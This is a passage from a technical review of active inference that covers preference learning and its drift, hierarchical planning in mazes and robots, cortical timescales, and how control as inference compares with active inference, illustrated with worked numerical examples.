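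Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri suggest that agents without intermediate goals might cope better if something blocked a route. That seems likely, but they did not test it. They also compare intermediate goals to reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where a designer adds rewards for progress towards a goal. Both require the designer to know something about the solution already. In this grid, the intermediate goals were the solution, so the better performance of agents that had them is not surprising.

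The test was small, so it supports only modest conclusions. With ten agents of each type, a difference between 75% and 71% could easily be due to chance. Moves always had the same result, and the shortest route used up the whole episode, so a single wrong move meant failure. The agents also didn't know their own past actions, which may have affected the results. The argument about risk is more general, because it applies whenever an agent compares a sharp preference distribution with predictions that differ in how vague they are.

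### Intended end states as constraints

An agent can also work out intermediate steps itself. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) gives agents an intended end state and has them plan backwards from it. In the three by three grid, the agent would list the squares one move from the goal, then those two moves away, and so on until the list included its own square. From the top left corner, this takes four rounds. The agent's next square must then be three moves from the goal, so it must move right or down. Any other move gets a large penalty, H, and the probability of an action becomes proportional to exp(−G − H), where G is the expected free energy.

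This method does not penalise the squares along the way, as a hard final goal does. It also leaves all six routes open, which hard intermediate goals do not, so the agent can choose between them for other reasons, such as gaining information. But the method requires reliable knowledge of what each action does, so an agent in its first episode on the grid could not make the list.

Friston and colleagues tested the method on three problems, including a simplified game of Pong modelled on a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish controlled the paddle. Missing the ball produced random input, which the agents avoided because it was unpredictable. Without intended end states, the agents managed rallies of up to seven hits on a small court but no more than four on a wider one, where they had to start moving the paddle earlier. When the researchers made hitting the ball an intended state,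 agents on the wider court reached four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after about three minutes.

In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, agents had to rearrange four balls on three towers. All of them scored only their next move. Agents given the target as a preference over observations solved problems that needed up to four moves. Agents given the target as an intended state solved all 100 problems, including some that needed eight moves or more. The backward search could cover 64 moves in milliseconds because it only records whether each arrangement can lead to the target, without calculating probabilities.

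The remaining test, a maze, combined an intended end state with ordinary preferences. The end state was a target square, and the preference distribution favored white squares over black ones. The agent took a shortcut across a black square when its preference for white was weak, but planned a path of about 20 steps that stayed on white squares when the preference was strong.

The procedure gave these agents no rewards, as Friston and colleagues stress, but telling an agent which states count as hits gives it the same information as a reward for hitting. The improvement comes mainly from the backward search, a standard dynamic programming technique that an agent with a reward function could also use.

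### Learning preferences by counting

In all these experiments, the designer decided what the agent wanted. Some researchers have tried to let agents learn it, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. In practice, the agent stores a positive number, called a count, for each outcome. The expected probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total:

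p(i) = aᵢ / Σ aⱼ

Each time the outcome occurs, the agent adds one to the count for that outcome, or some other amount if the designer has chosen a different learning rate.

The total determines how fast a preference can change. Suppose two people both prefer tea to coffee by two to one, and each then drinks coffee ten times.

| Starting counts (tea, coffee) | Preference for tea before | Preference for tea after |
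|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 66.7% | 15.4% |
| 200, 100 | 66.7% | 64.5% |

The ten coffees make up 77% of the evidence in the first row and 3% in the second. A large total count therefore works like high precision. A preference backed by 300 counts is a nearly fixed prior during ten observations, but not during thousands, because the counts keep accumulating.

Agents can use the same method to learn how the world works. The agents in the grid updated counts for the results of their moves after every episode, so they learned more slowly than they perceived and planned. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) points out that as counts build up, beliefs become entrenched, and the agent may adapt poorly when its surroundings change.

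Counting events is clearly appropriate for forming beliefs about the world, since frequent events are more probable, but it is much less clear that an agent should prefer frequent events.

### Agents that come to prefer what they get

Learning preferences can go wrong, as it did for the frozen lake agents that learned to prefer holes. Their lake, in the 2019 paper *Active Inference*, was also a three-by-three grid. One square contained a Frisbee, which was the intended goal, and another contained a hole. An agent that entered either square stayed there for the rest of the episode.

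The agents could observe three outcomes: positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. Each outcome started with a count of one, and the agents kept separate counts for each time step. An agent that was in the hole at the fourth step of five successive episodes would have counts of 1 positive, 6 negative and 1 neutral for that step, and a 75% preference for being in the hole. In ten simulations of each kind, agents that reached the hole or the Frisbee early came to seek it out. Agents that were also learning about the lake explored it at first, but after five episodes they went straight to the hole.

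Luck largely determined which outcome came first, and preference learning then made that outcome permanent. In another part of the study, agents with no preferences reached the Frisbee in about 50% of episodes, because they learned where both special squares were once they found either one.

To see how this happens, suppose each plan leads to one certain outcome, no plan provides any information, and the agent samples its plan from the softmax. An outcome's log-preference is the logarithm of its count, minus a constant. The softmax exponentiates this value, so the agent chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to how often it has occurred.

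Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, the proportion of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan would repeat its first outcome forever. In both cases, the agent's final preference depends on its early history, not on any feature of the outcomes.

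The 2019 paper accepts this result. In its view, an active inference agent succeeds if it develops and maintains consistent behaviour, even if an observer thinks the behaviour is a mistake. The paper also argues that the outcomes an agent can achieve keep it viable.

That argument is stronger for animals than for simulated agents. An animal cannot learn from events that kill it, so whatever it experiences often is at least survivable. A simulated agent restarts after every fall, so its experience can include any number of fatal falls. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe agents whose preferences lead them to visit some states more often than others. Preference learning works in the opposite direction, deriving preferences from frequent visits. This is reasonable if the agent chose those visits, but an agent that starts without preferences did not choose them for any reason that could justify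 wanting more of them.

### Preference learning in larger worlds

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended the method to agents that used neural networks to learn from images, and called their version Pepper. They first trained each agent's model of the world, then froze it and let only the preferences change over 50 episodes. Any change in behaviour during those episodes therefore came from preference learning.

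One set of experiments used a larger frozen lake whose map could change during an episode. The researchers measured exploration by how much an agent's paths differed between episodes. When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over states stayed in a small area and became increasingly sure that they preferred it. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring and went to the nearer of two preferred places.

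Sajid and colleagues conclude that learned preferences produce a trade-off between exploring and satisfying preferences. But agents without preference learning also explored more when the map changed, because they had more uncertainty to resolve. Learned preferences therefore better explain why agents settled down than why they explored.

Agents that learned preferences over reward observations also explored more when the map changed more often, but the preferences they learned did not clearly differ. Most squares in the lake were neutral, which biased the agents' preferences towards neutral squares. The researchers concluded that the method needs a rich set of categories to produce distinct preferences.

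The other experiments took place in a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles. All three agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. When one started next to a wall, it stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to rapidly accumulating counts, the small number of possible states, and a model that predicted the future well. These agents learned their expectations in the room, so the usual reply to the dark-room objection, that people expect to be elsewhere, does not apply to them.

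The researchers acknowledge that without a reward signal, a designer has no clear way to control the agent. They advise against using Pepper in applications that need this control, such as self-driving cars, unless someone supervises the agent while it forms precise preferences.

### Learning preferences from experts

An agent can avoid reinforcing its own accidents by learning from someone else's behaviour. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) used 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs to train a neural network to predict what an expert would observe next, given the current observation. They used this prediction as the preference distribution, and trained agents to maximise its logarithm plus a bonus for gaining information.

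Shin and colleagues call the learned preference local because it depends on where the agent is, whereas a global preference, such as a bell curve centred on the goal, is the same everywhere. In the mountain car problem, a global preference penalises the car for first driving away from the goal. A local preference can favour moving away at first and approaching later, so it replaces intermediate goals that a designer would otherwise have to specify.

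The researchers tested the method on the mountain car, the cart-pole and the acrobot, averaging each result over 50 runs. They report that learned preferences worked better than global ones, especially on the mountain car, where agents with a global preference learned little. They did not try a global preference on the acrobot because it was unclear what that preference should be. The bonus for information made no significant difference, and agents without it learned faster at first on the cart-pole. The paper's table and discussion number the experimental settings differently, which makes the individual comparisons hard to check.

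Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ways of learning from experts. On the mountain car and the cart-pole, it did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, did about as well as their method on the mountain car and better on the cart-pole. The results show that an agent can learn usable preferences from demonstrations, but they don't show that doing so helps much on simple problems. The researchers also found training unstable.

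Because the agent's mistakes are not added to the expert's record, they cannot change its preferences. The agent will still copy the expert's bad habits, and it has little guidance in situations the expert never faced. *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (2026) develops the approach for robots with few demonstrations. Given a goal, such as an instruction or an image, its agent predicts both what will happen and what it would prefer to happen, and learns to reduce the difference between them.

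### Forgetting and fixed components

Agents that learn from their own experience need some other protection against drift. One option is forgetting, which Sajid and colleagues tested by deleting preferences older than five episodes. Agents on an unchanging lake then slowly replaced one preferred state with another, remained less certain of their preferences, and explored more consistently. Forgetting kept them from settling permanently on one preferred state, but their preferences still came from their recent experience.

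A gentler method lets each count decay towards a fixed starting value. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) models people's choices in a laboratory task and uses this method for their beliefs about how likely different outcomes are. If the method were applied to preferences, the starting values would be a fixed part of the agent's preferences, to which it returns.

Suppose an agent on the frozen lake accidentally falls into the hole in every episode. Each time, every count first moves a tenth of the way back to its starting value, and then the hole's count rises by one. The hole's count stops growing at 10 above its starting value, where the two changes balance. In general, the limit is 1/λ above the starting value, where λ is the rate of forgetting. The table shows the agent's preferences after 200 falls. "Flat" means the Frisbee, the hole and the neutral outcome all start with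 a count of 1, and "anchored" means the Frisbee starts with 30 instead.

| Starting counts | Forgetting | Preference for Frisbee | Preference for hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0.5% | 99.0% |
| Flat | 10% per episode | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Anchored | None | 12.9% | 86.6% |
| Anchored | 10% per episode | 71.4% | 26.2% |

Only the agent with both protections still prefers the Frisbee. An anchor without forgetting only delays the drift, because the hole's count eventually exceeds the Frisbee's initial 30. Forgetting without an anchor only weakens the preference for the hole. With both, the anchor works if the Frisbee's initial count exceeds those of the other outcomes by more than 1/λ. If the Frisbee started at 10, the hole would reach 11 and overtake it. The designer therefore has to choose what the agent should keep preferring and how much contrary experience it should withstand, which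 brings back much of the work that preference learning was meant to avoid.

A stricter solution is to fix the preferences and let the agent learn only how to satisfy them. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes a common version, in which preferences over observations stay the same while Dirichlet counts record which states produce those observations. The states the agent seeks can therefore change as it learns. An agent that kept falling into the hole would learn that the hole produces bad outcomes, and would avoid it more reliably the more often it fell.

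Fixed preferences can leave gaps in what an agent learns, because they affect where it goes. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports this in simulated agents with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. The agents' learning rule did not include preferences, but changing the preferences changed what the agents learned. An agent that concentrated on relieving one need experienced a narrower range of bodily states, and its beliefs about the states it rarely reached stayed close to their starting values. It could therefore be wrong about those states without finding out, just as a grid-world agent that has followed only one route could be wrong about the rest of the grid.

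## Navigation and robot control with slow and fast levels

In the grid world, intermediate goals helped agents learn, but the designer had to supply them. A hierarchical agent can produce its own by planning at two or more levels, where the choice at each level sets the next goal for the level below.

Active inference researchers call this kind of model a deep temporal model. Da Costa and colleagues compare its levels to the hands of a clock, where the fast hand makes a full turn before the slow hand moves by one mark. One time step at the upper level covers a whole episode of observations and actions at the lower level. Belief updates at the lower level are conditioned on the upper state, and each finished episode serves as an outcome from which the upper state is inferred.

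*Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) shows how one level can set goals for the level below. In its example, fast variables change at every time step and slow variables at every second step. An "action" at one level consists of parameters for the preference distribution of the level below, so preferences can vary over time. The top level's own state has no preference distribution, which leaves open where the agent's highest goals come from.

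Dividing a plan in this way saves a lot of calculation. An agent with three possible moves has 3¹², or 531,441, plans that are 12 moves long. Suppose instead that the upper level chooses one of three destinations four times in a row, and each destination is three moves away. The upper level compares 81 sequences of destinations, and the lower level compares 27 sequences of moves on each of the four legs, for a total of 189. However, the agent never considers routes that miss those destinations.

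### From visiting family to moving a hand

Suppose someone wants to be with their family at the weekend.

| Level | Length of one step | Preferred outcome | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Hours or days | Being with family on Saturday | Fly on Friday |
| Booking | About a minute | Having a ticket for Friday | Press "Buy" |
| Hand | A fraction of a second | Finger on the button | Move the arm |

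Each action in the last column sets the preferred outcome in the row below. Once the trip level selects flying, the booking level's preference distribution assigns high probability to having a Friday ticket. Pressing "Buy" then becomes the best action, so the hand level's distribution assigns high probability to the finger being on the button. When the finger gets there, the hand level sends a signal to the booking level, which can move on to its next step.

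Now suppose the payment fails. The finger reached the button, so the hand level has nothing to correct. The booking level has to work out whether the website has a temporary fault or the flight is full. Say it starts with a 20% probability that the flight is full, and that payments fail 95% of the time on a full flight and 10% of the time otherwise. One failure raises the probability of a full flight to 70%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the level reports failure once this probability passes 90%, the person tries twice before giving up on the flight. The trip level then chooses the train, which gives the booking level a new preference, while the preference for being with family stays the same.

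Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, built a simulated household robot that works in a similar way. Its top level tracks the robot and the object it needs, and decides whether to move, pick up or put down. A middle level stores several directions for approaching an object. If a pick or place fails, the middle level switches to another direction, which gives the controller below a new goal. The controller moves the arm and wheels together. If the arm cannot reach its target, the remaining error also drives the wheels, so the robot moves closer.

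The researchers tested the robot on three tasks from the Habitat benchmark and compared it with the strongest earlier system, which used reinforcement learning.

| Task | Hierarchical active inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying away five objects | 72.5% | 71% |
| Moving groceries in and out of a fridge | 77% | 64% |
| Setting a table from a closed drawer and fridge | 50% | 29% |
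| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The earlier system ran its skills in a fixed order and did not replan after a failure, so the ability to retry may explain part of the difference. But the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much. The earlier system trained each of its seven skills for 100 million steps, while Pezzato and colleagues tuned theirs by hand over a few episodes. Their robot also had a floor map and information on whether drawers and fridges were open, and it planned its routes with a standard pathfinding algorithm, not active inference.

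### Slow clocks and priors that expect little change

A level can change slowly because it rarely updates, or because it updates often but only slightly, since under its prior the thing it tracks is stable. These two causes have different effects.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity through noisy observations, shows how the prior matters. At each step, the filter increases its uncertainty to allow for drift, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new observation. Suppose the observation noise has a variance of 1 and the quantity drifts with variance d per step. The filter's variance just before each observation settles at

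P = (d + √(d² + 4d)) / 2

and the observation closes a fraction K = P / (P + 1) of the gap between the estimate and what the agent observes. If d = 1, P is 1.618 and each observation closes about 62% of the error. If d = 0.01, P is 0.105 and each observation closes only about 9.5%.

A level with a slow clock uses the same drift setting as the fast filter, d = 1, but takes only every tenth observation. A variance of 10 builds up between updates, so P is 10.9 and each update closes 92% of the error. The table shows how far each estimate moves, on average, when the true value jumps by 10 units just after the slow level updates.

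| Steps since the jump | d = 1, every step | d = 0.01, every step | d = 1, every tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.9 |

The level with the slow clock uses no observations between its updates, then almost replaces its estimate with the new observation. If that observation is wrong by 10 units, the estimate moves by 9.2 units. The level whose model predicts little change starts to respond immediately, but a single misleading observation moves its estimate by only about 1 unit.

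This second kind of slowness lets an agent keep its goals stable while changing how it pursues them. A traveller can change their mind about the best flight with each search result, but one bad search barely affects whether they think the trip is worthwhile. The filter tracks beliefs, so it applies to goals only when the preferences the upper level sends down depend on its beliefs, and not to a fixed set point like 37 °C. Preferences learned by counting without forgetting resemble a filter with no drift, because each observation changes them less than the one before.

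A slow level fails to adapt when the world changes faster than its prior allows. With d = 0.01, the filter needs 24 observations to close 90% of an error, compared with three when d = 1. A very large error does not speed it up, because K depends only on the assumed variances. Under the slow filter's model, an error of 10 units is a 9.5 standard deviation event, yet the filter still closes only 9.5% of it. If the traveller's family had moved to another city, a level like this would keep sending the old destination to the levels below, which would keep booking flights there. To avoid this, the agent also has to estimate how fast things are changing, or treat a very large error as a sign that its model is wrong.

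People's judgements of time similarly combine old and new evidence. Their estimates of how long something lasted shift towards the average of earlier durations and towards the one just before. Fountas and Zakharov (2022), in *Bayesian sense of time in biological and artificial brains*, describe work by de Jong and colleagues in which a Kalman filter reproduced both biases better than non-Bayesian methods. This is evidence about how people update expectations, but it doesn't show how they update goals.

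### Remembering which way to turn in a maze

*Bridging Cognitive Maps* (Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) gives an example of a two-level agent, which models rats in a W-shaped maze. Each of the maze's three corridors has a reward at its end, but the rat gets the rewards only if it visits the corridors in the order left, centre, right, centre. The correct choice from an outer corridor is always the centre, but from the centre the rat has to remember which outer corridor it came from.

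The lower level represents the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, and contains a map of the maze. It receives a view of the three-by-three patch of squares around the agent, which can turn left, turn right or move forward. There are only 20 different views, so many places look the same. The map has several possible states for each view, and the agent tells them apart by what it saw and did earlier.

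The upper level represents the medial prefrontal cortex and contains a map of the task. It needs only four states to follow the rule: left, right, centre after left, and centre after right. Each of its actions is to go to the end of a particular corridor.

When the upper level selects a corridor, it sets the lower level's preference distribution to a soft goal, like those in the grid world, centred on the end of that corridor. The lower level then needs to plan only one move ahead, because it can always head for a more preferred place. Once its free energy falls below a threshold, which indicates high confidence that it has arrived, it sends its location to the upper level. The upper level checks for a reward, updates its beliefs and chooses the next corridor. Each upper-level step therefore lasts as long as the journey takes, rather than a fixed time.

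Van de Maele and colleagues ran 20 trials of 300 steps. The agent's choices were almost perfect from the outer corridors and over 80% correct from the centre. The researchers then stopped the upper level from carrying its beliefs from one step to the next. The agent could still locate itself and return correctly to the centre, but its choices from the centre fell to chance. Jadhav and colleagues had found the same pattern in rats in 2012, when they disrupted short bursts of activity in the hippocampus.

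In a harder version, the agent had to learn three rules and work out which one applied. It usually switched soon after the rule changed. This upper level can adapt faster than the slow Kalman filter because it represents the rules as separate possibilities. A few missed rewards can move most of the probability directly from one rule to another.

The same disruption did more damage in this version, because the agent also lost track of the rule. The table compares its behaviour with that of rats in a 2022 experiment by Den Bakker and colleagues, who disrupted prefrontal activity just after the bursts in the hippocampus.

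| Pattern of visits | Intact agent | Disrupted agent | Disrupted rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alternation | 76.0% | 16.8% | 35% |
| Alternation by a different rule | 1.1% | 13.6% | 20% |
| Back and forth between two corridors | 2.4% | 38.5% | 15% |
| Circling through all three | 8.8% | 17.3% | 10% |

The model reproduced every kind of error the rats made, but it went back and forth far more often than they did. The proportions of the different errors depend on habits the agent learned in training, so they are weaker evidence for the model than the kinds of error it made.

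Van de Maele and colleagues also blocked all messages from the lower level to the upper one. The agent then kept returning to the centre corridor. It still went to a distinctive junction to check its position, but the upper level received no signal that the agent had arrived, so it never chose another goal. The researchers present this as a prediction that nobody has tested in animals.

*Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* presents a different model of the same two brain regions. It predicts that blocking prefrontal input to the hippocampus should not impair behaviour if the animal can see everything it needs when it chooses. In Van de Maele and colleagues' model, that input carries the destination, so blocking it should leave the animal without a goal in any task. An experiment with fully visible cues could help decide between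 the two models.

The results do not show that the task requires two levels. Van de Maele and colleagues accept that a single map of places and rules could solve it, although such a map might be harder to retrain when the rule changes. They also trained both maps in advance and specified that only the ends of corridors mattered to the upper level. The designers therefore identified the useful intermediate goals themselves, which is often the hardest part of hierarchical planning.

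### A robot arm with slow and fast states

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) applied a hierarchical model to a physical robot arm. The arm worked at a table that held a dish, a pan, a lidded pot, and one or both of two balls, one red and one blue. It had to move a particular ball or open or close the pot, and its goal was given as a picture of the desired result.

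The robot's world model has a slow state with a time constant of 32 and a fast state with a time constant of 4. Both states update five times a second. At each update, a unit in the slow state moves roughly 1/32 of the way towards its new value, and a unit in the fast state moves roughly 1/4 of the way. The slow state resembles the Kalman filter designed for little change, except that the robot's designers chose the rate directly. Fujii and Murata expected the slow state to represent lasting facts, such as where the balls were, and the fast state to represent passing details.

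The robot plans on a slower timescale, using 64 "abstract actions" learned from human demonstrations. Each covers 50 steps of movement, or ten seconds, and might move a ball from the dish to the pan. A separate network predicts the slow state at the end of each action without simulating the steps in between. The robot then scores all 64 predictions by expected free energy, using a preference distribution centred on the goal picture, and carries out the best action. Scoring them took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when the robot simulated every step.

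The table gives success rates over 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid. The diffusion policy is an established method that learns to copy demonstrations.

| Method | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening lid | Closing lid | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Without slow and fast states | 41.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| Without abstract predictions | 40.0% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.2% |
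| Diffusion policy | 18.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 24.4% |

Both parts of the hierarchy helped overall, but each trial lasted only 50 steps, the length of one abstract action, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could combine several of them. The slow state also did not set goals for the fast state, because the goal picture went directly into the score. The results are therefore evidence that slow states improve prediction, which is only part of what a hierarchy of goals has to do.

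Most failures came from bad predictions. In one case, the model predicted a red ball when the table had only a blue one. In others, the robot closed its gripper without grasping the ball and then moved as if to put it down.

On the simulated CALVIN benchmark, the system succeeded only slightly more often than the diffusion policy overall (37.5% to 34.8%). It was much better at moving a slider (43.8% to 1.6%) and handling a drawer (93.8% to 68.3%), but it never managed to switch a light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did 52.6% of the time. These results vary too much between tasks to support Fujii and Murata's claim that their approach is robust.

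Fujii and Murata also tested curiosity. The blue ball was in the pan and the lid was on the pot, so the red ball might have been in the pot. The robot could move the blue ball to its goal or lift the lid to look. Moving the ball scored better when the precision of the preference distribution was set to 100, and lifting the lid scored better when it was set to 0.0001. As in the earlier experiments with learned world models, the designer had to choose how much weight to give the goal relative to information. Fujii and Murata did not test whether looking helped the robot complete a task.

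### Replanning when something goes wrong

A robot that commits to ten seconds of movement cannot respond if it drops something after two. Shorter commitments solve this but require more planning, which can be very slow. In *RoboMATCH*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) used the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to control a robot directly, and waiting for the model took up more than 90% of the task time.

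Their solution runs the large model in response to events instead of on a fixed clock. The large model writes a plan, a batch of movements and a set of conditions for interrupting the batch. For example, the robot should stop if an object it is carrying shifts too far relative to the gripper. A simple local program checks these conditions at every control step without calling the large model. If one holds, the program stops the batch and sends the measurements to the large model, which can then correct the movement, change how the robot handles the object, or replan the affected parts of the task.

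This happens only during large movements. During delicate work, the robot finishes its current batch of at most ten steps before reporting, because brief disturbances are common when it is touching things. A missing measurement also interrupts a large movement, so the robot does not assume success just because no problem was reported.

Across six simulated tasks, the average score rose from 0.338 to 0.683, while the robot's requests for new movements fell by 24.6%. Tests with some components removed indicated that the improvement did not come only from making fewer requests. The system uses written conditions where active inference would use preference distributions, but in both cases a slow level can keep its plan for longer if a faster process detects when the plan has failed.

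Adjusting the timing does not determine what the levels should be. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes hierarchical planning and control as unsolved in robotics, because engineers typically design a robot's hierarchy by hand and then leave it fixed.

### Timescales in the cortex

The brain also seems to have slow and fast levels. Frölich, Marković and Kiebel (2020), in *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference*, review two main studies. Murray and colleagues (2014) combined single-neuron recordings from six primate studies and measured how long a neuron's current firing rate helps predict its later firing rate. This time was short in sensory areas, longer in parietal association cortex, and longest in medial prefrontal areas and the anterior cingulate cortex. The order matched the hierarchy that anatomists had inferred from long-range connections. Hasson and colleagues (2008)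 used brain scans to estimate the period over which each area of the human brain combines recent input. This period was short in the primary visual cortex and longer in higher areas.

Neither result shows that the slow areas represent goals. Hasson and colleagues measured how areas combine incoming information, which is part of perception, and Murray and colleagues measured how long activity persists, whatever it represents. An observer also needs slow and fast states to understand someone else's behaviour. In an example from Frölich and colleagues, a runner's general direction changes slowly while the runner's limbs move quickly, and an observer has to track both even though they don't share the runner's goal.

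Other work connects the prefrontal cortex more closely with goals. In *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference*, Parr, Rikhye and colleagues (2019) modelled a task in which a cue tells a mouse whether to choose a visual or an auditory target. The mouse has to remember the cue during a delay, and animals without a working prefrontal cortex do badly on tasks like this. Because the remembered cue determines what the mouse should do, it is closer to a goal than a lasting sensation is, although it could also just be a memory. Van de Maele and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Basu and co-authors, which found that the orbitofrontal cortex represents places an animal is going to visit. That is direct evidence of goals in the brain, but it does not show that slower areas in general set preferences for faster ones. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo,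 Rigoli and Friston (2015) propose, as a working hypothesis, that prefrontal loops guide simpler sensorimotor loops.

Researchers could test this idea by changing an animal's goal while keeping what it senses the same. If slow activity represents the goal, it should change when the goal does, and the preferences in faster areas should then change too.

Frölich and colleagues prefer to define the hierarchy by time, because it is hard to say what counts as abstract outside an experiment. Slower levels are often more abstract, as when making tea lasts longer and is more abstract than pouring the water, but this is not always so. The vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps a person's gaze steady by turning the eyes as the head moves. The strength of this reflex is very concrete, yet *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes how it changes slowly when someone gets new glasses. After the person has learned both settings,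 they can switch between them very quickly. Whose turn it is in a card game is an abstract fact that can change every few seconds. A model that ranked its levels only by speed would put the strength of the eye reflex above the state of the game.

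## Planning by assuming success

In the jacket example, assuming a person would be warm raised the probability that they would take a jacket from 50% to about 90%. Control as inference turns this step into a general method of planning. The agent assumes its task will go well, then infers which actions would explain that success.

### A variable for success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the usual version. The designer starts with a model of how actions change the state, which contains no goals, and adds a variable O for each time step. O is 1 if the step went well and 0 if it did not, and its probability depends on the reward:

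p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward can be above zero. The designer can subtract the highest possible reward from all of them, which does not affect the agent's choices. The agent then sets every O to 1, as if it had observed this, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions:

p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))

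Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory if the agent acts at random.

Suppose three actions are certain to lead to outcomes A, B and C respectively, which have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Assuming success gives the actions probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These match the probabilities of A, B and C in the preference distribution, but here they describe how often the agent takes each action.

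In a longer task, the agent can avoid listing every trajectory by working backwards from the last step and calculating, for each state, the probability that everything will go well from there on. The logarithms of these probabilities act like the value functions of reinforcement learning. If each action's result is certain, the agent's behaviour maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its choices. This approach is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. One example is SAC, one of the methods that Nuijten and de Vries compared with their agent.

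### Goals as evidence or as priors

Control as inference puts the goal in a likelihood, the probability of success given a state and an action. The agent treats success as evidence, and its model of the world stays unbiased. A designer can therefore change the reward without changing the model, and the agent can use the model to predict outcomes it does not want. Active inference has no variable for success and instead puts the goal in a prior over observations, p̃(o), as Millidge and colleagues explain in their comparison of the two methods.

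Active inference gives up some of this separation but gives the agent a reason to seek information. When the goal is in a prior over observations, the biased model is p̃(o) p(s|o). The agent compares its prediction of the state with p(s|o), the belief that Bayes' rule would give it after the observation, and this comparison produces the information gain. When the goal is in a likelihood, the agent compares its prediction with p(s), its ordinary model of the state, and the difference is zero if the prediction is accurate. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent using control as inference explores only by making its actions more random.

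The contrast is smaller when the agent cannot see the state directly. In that case, Millidge and colleagues' version of control as inference penalises ambiguous observations. This penalty alone would send the rat in the T-maze to the cue, because its possible first moves differ in ambiguity by exactly as much as in information gain. But suppose the rat could also look at a blank wall, and had no preference between seeing the wall and seeing the cue. The wall always looks the same, so it is unambiguous but reveals nothing. The ambiguity penalty would leave the rat indifferent between the wall and the cue, whereas active inference would favour the cue by 0.693 nats.

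Millidge and colleagues connect the choice to a wider disagreement about perception. Control as inference fits the common view in machine learning that perception should produce an accurate picture of the world for a separate planner to use. Active inference fits theories that treat perception and action as a continuous loop, in which biased perception can be useful.

*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (Imohiosen, Watson and Peters, 2020) argues that the two methods can be made equivalent. In this view, active inference is control as inference for an agent that cannot see the whole state and whose costs depend on its observations. The paper treats a goal as a measurement that has not happened yet. For example, the cold swimmer could record past temperature readings, add a reading of 37 °C for an hour from now, and infer which states and actions would explain the whole record. The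 same inference estimates past states and selects future actions.

The same Gaussian formula can be used for estimation and control. Its standard deviation represents sensor noise for a past reading, and how much it matters if the swimmer misses the target for a future one. Imohiosen and colleagues see the success variable as just a way to include costs that do not have this form. They tested the method on a simple linear system, where it estimated the state for 50 steps and then switched to control. It found the same solution as standard optimal control, although they used little noise, so chance had little effect.

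The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Imohiosen and colleagues apply the same free energy to the past and the future, so their objective has no term for expected information. Millidge and colleagues also found that active inference matches control as inference if the goal is in the likelihood and the state is observable in control as inference. The methods are therefore equivalent if the information-seeking term is removed from active inference, and the remaining disagreement is partly about whether a theory without that term is still active inference.

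Some researchers now use the broader definition. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Adamiat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes active inference as a form of control as inference that came from neuroscience. The paper's agent solves the mountain car problem with simulated spiking neurons, and has preferences over future observations instead of a reward function.

### Assuming good luck

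Planning by assuming success works badly when results depend on chance. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 or −3 with equal probability.

| | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 0 |
| Average of exp(reward) | 2.72 | 10.07 |
| Probability after assuming success | 21% | 79% |
| Probability with the world's dynamics held fixed | 73% | 27% |

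The agent usually gambles, although the safe action is better on average. Nearly all of the gamble's 10.07 comes from winning, which contributes 10.04. Losing contributes only 0.02, so the agent would still gamble 79% of the time if the loss were −300.

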